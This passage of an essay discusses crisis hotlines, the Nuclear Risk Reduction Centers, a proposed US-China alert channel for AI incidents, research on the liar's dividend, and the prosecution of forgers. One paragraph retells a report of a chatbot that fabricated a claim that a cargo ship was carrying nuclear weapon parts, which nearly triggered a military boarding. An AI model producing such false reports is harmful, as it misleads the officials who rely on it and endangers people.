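The US and Soviet governments set up the Washington–Moscow hotline for this in 1963, after nearly going to war the year before. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington still sent messages by telegraph runner. Miller (2020) quotes a US paper from December 1962, which warned that one side could easily see hostile intent where there was none.

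The hotline was a pair of teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. The machines encrypted every message with a tape of random characters, used only once, that matched a tape at the other end. Someone who tapped into the cable without the tape could send only gibberish. Operators also exchanged test messages every hour, so they would soon notice if the line had failed. The 2008 hoaxer fooled Pakistan's presidential staff with a voice and a name, which would not have got him onto such a line.

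The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine messages. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. The State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* describes watch officers who work around the clock and translate notifications in six languages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff test the line with human contact every two hours. In 2022 the Americans sent 1,182 notifications under the New START treaty alone and received 891.

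Most of these messages follow agreed formats and need no senior official's approval. A forger would need access to the line and knowledge of the format, and staff who handle thousands of genuine messages would have a good chance of noticing an odd one. The centers can also send unscheduled messages. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level and used the channel to tell Moscow, "This is not directed at Russia".

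Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russia's early-warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket as a possible attack. Norway had sent Russia's foreign ministry an authentic notice of the launch, but it never reached the people watching the radar, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

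The centers' record is hard to judge because no one can know how many wars they prevented, if any. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers reduce misunderstanding but were never meant to deal with deliberate threats. Russia kept the line open after suspending New START in 2023, so such a channel can stay open after a party suspends the agreement it serves.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

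The United States and China have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and agreed on a defence line in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Neither has been dependable. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the defence line need 48 hours' notice. American calls also went unanswered in 1999, after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan.

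On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced an agreement to establish the system, and China's government confirmed it the following day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence each government used, and the two are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Because the official texts match so closely, a forged version of the announcement would be easy to expose.

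Much less is known about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the public statements did not specify who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The leaders' public remarks in Shenzhen did not provide these details either. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, thinks the main disagreement is over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security.

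Wang also retells a CNN report about the kind of mistake the channel might catch. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. This was a software error, not a forgery, and neither government has linked it to the new channel. But a phone call to Beijing wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter, because China would have denied the shipment whether or not the report was true.

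Questions about forged statements would be easier to settle, but existing proposals don't cover them. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. A fake announcement that a Chinese laboratory had abandoned its safety limits wouldn't meet that definition.

The channel could handle forgeries with one more type of message, which would quote a statement and ask whether it is genuine. The reply would be yes or no, with no comment on the contents. For this to work within an hour, both sides would need:

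- staff on duty day and night who can answer without asking a minister. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that Chinese officials aren't used to routine messages that nobody above them oversees;
- a direct line to each country's leading developers, because the forged words might be a company's. Elmgren and Koh suggest the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI companies, as the technical partner;
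- frequent, harmless use, so that a question about a forgery doesn't itself look like a sign of alarm.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding a joint review after each incident. This could help when a forgery did some damage before anyone exposed it, because one side may have moved chips or staff in response and the other may have noticed.

### When speakers disown the truth

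All these remedies rely on people believing a denial, but a speaker can also deny a real statement or recording. The advantage this gives the speaker is known as the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to measure the effect of politicians falsely calling true stories fake. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. The comparison group saw no reply.

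After written stories, the false replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first study, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. In the one study that asked whether the politician had really made the remark, the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%.

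The replies mostly failed when participants had seen the remark on video. Only one of four tests with video showed a gain. It ran in November 2022, just after an election, when more people had heard of deepfakes than at the time of the first study. Fake video has improved greatly since then, so the protection video gave against false denials may have weakened. Schiff and colleagues also point out that if viewers trust video over a politician's denial, the victim of a convincing deepfake may not be believed either.

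Calling the story fake did not work significantly better than a plain denial. The term "fake news" may therefore have added little to an old tactic, although the researchers allow that plain denials may work better now than they used to. In a separate experiment, they found that fact-checking can remove the gain.

These were politicians and members of the public, and an AI developer's rivals would look harder at the evidence. How much a denial should persuade them depends on whether the supposed speaker would have wanted the statement public. A company has little reason to disown a press release it really issued, but strong reason to disown a genuine leaked memo. Suppose companies disown 99% of forgeries of either kind, but only 1% of their genuine press releases and 60% of their genuine leaked memos. A reader who initially thought a document was 50% likely to be real should, after the company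 disowns it, lower that to about 1% for a press release and 38% for a memo.

Rivals can safely believe a developer that disowns an announcement. But if a developer dismisses a leaked email about secret training as a forgery, rivals shouldn't trust the denial alone. They would need an outside evaluator or the email's original signature to settle whether the email is real. Making all denials more believable would also help a developer that was cheating.

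### Punishing the forger

The threat of prison might deter some forgers. In the United States, prosecutors can charge a forger who deceives investors with securities fraud, or with wire fraud if the aim was to obtain money, and either crime can bring 20 years in prison. A forger can be convicted without having traded, but a trade often leads investigators to a suspect and shows intent, so pranksters and activists are harder to catch and less likely to face charges.

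Distance also protects forgers. Jakob and Council, the only two people behind the well-known market hoaxes who are known to have gone to prison, were both in the United States. Craig, in Scotland, made only a token payment, and there seem to be no reports of a criminal trial. In 2016 US prosecutors charged two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army over hacks that included the false White House tweet. They were believed to be in Syria, and the FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to the arrest of each. Neither seems to have stood trial.

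When the forger is a government, courts can do even less, because states are largely immune from prosecution and don't usually hand over their own agents. Other governments can impose sanctions, expel diplomats or publish what they know. Publicity did little in the Qatar case, where the blockade continued for more than three years after the press reported the suspected Emirati role.
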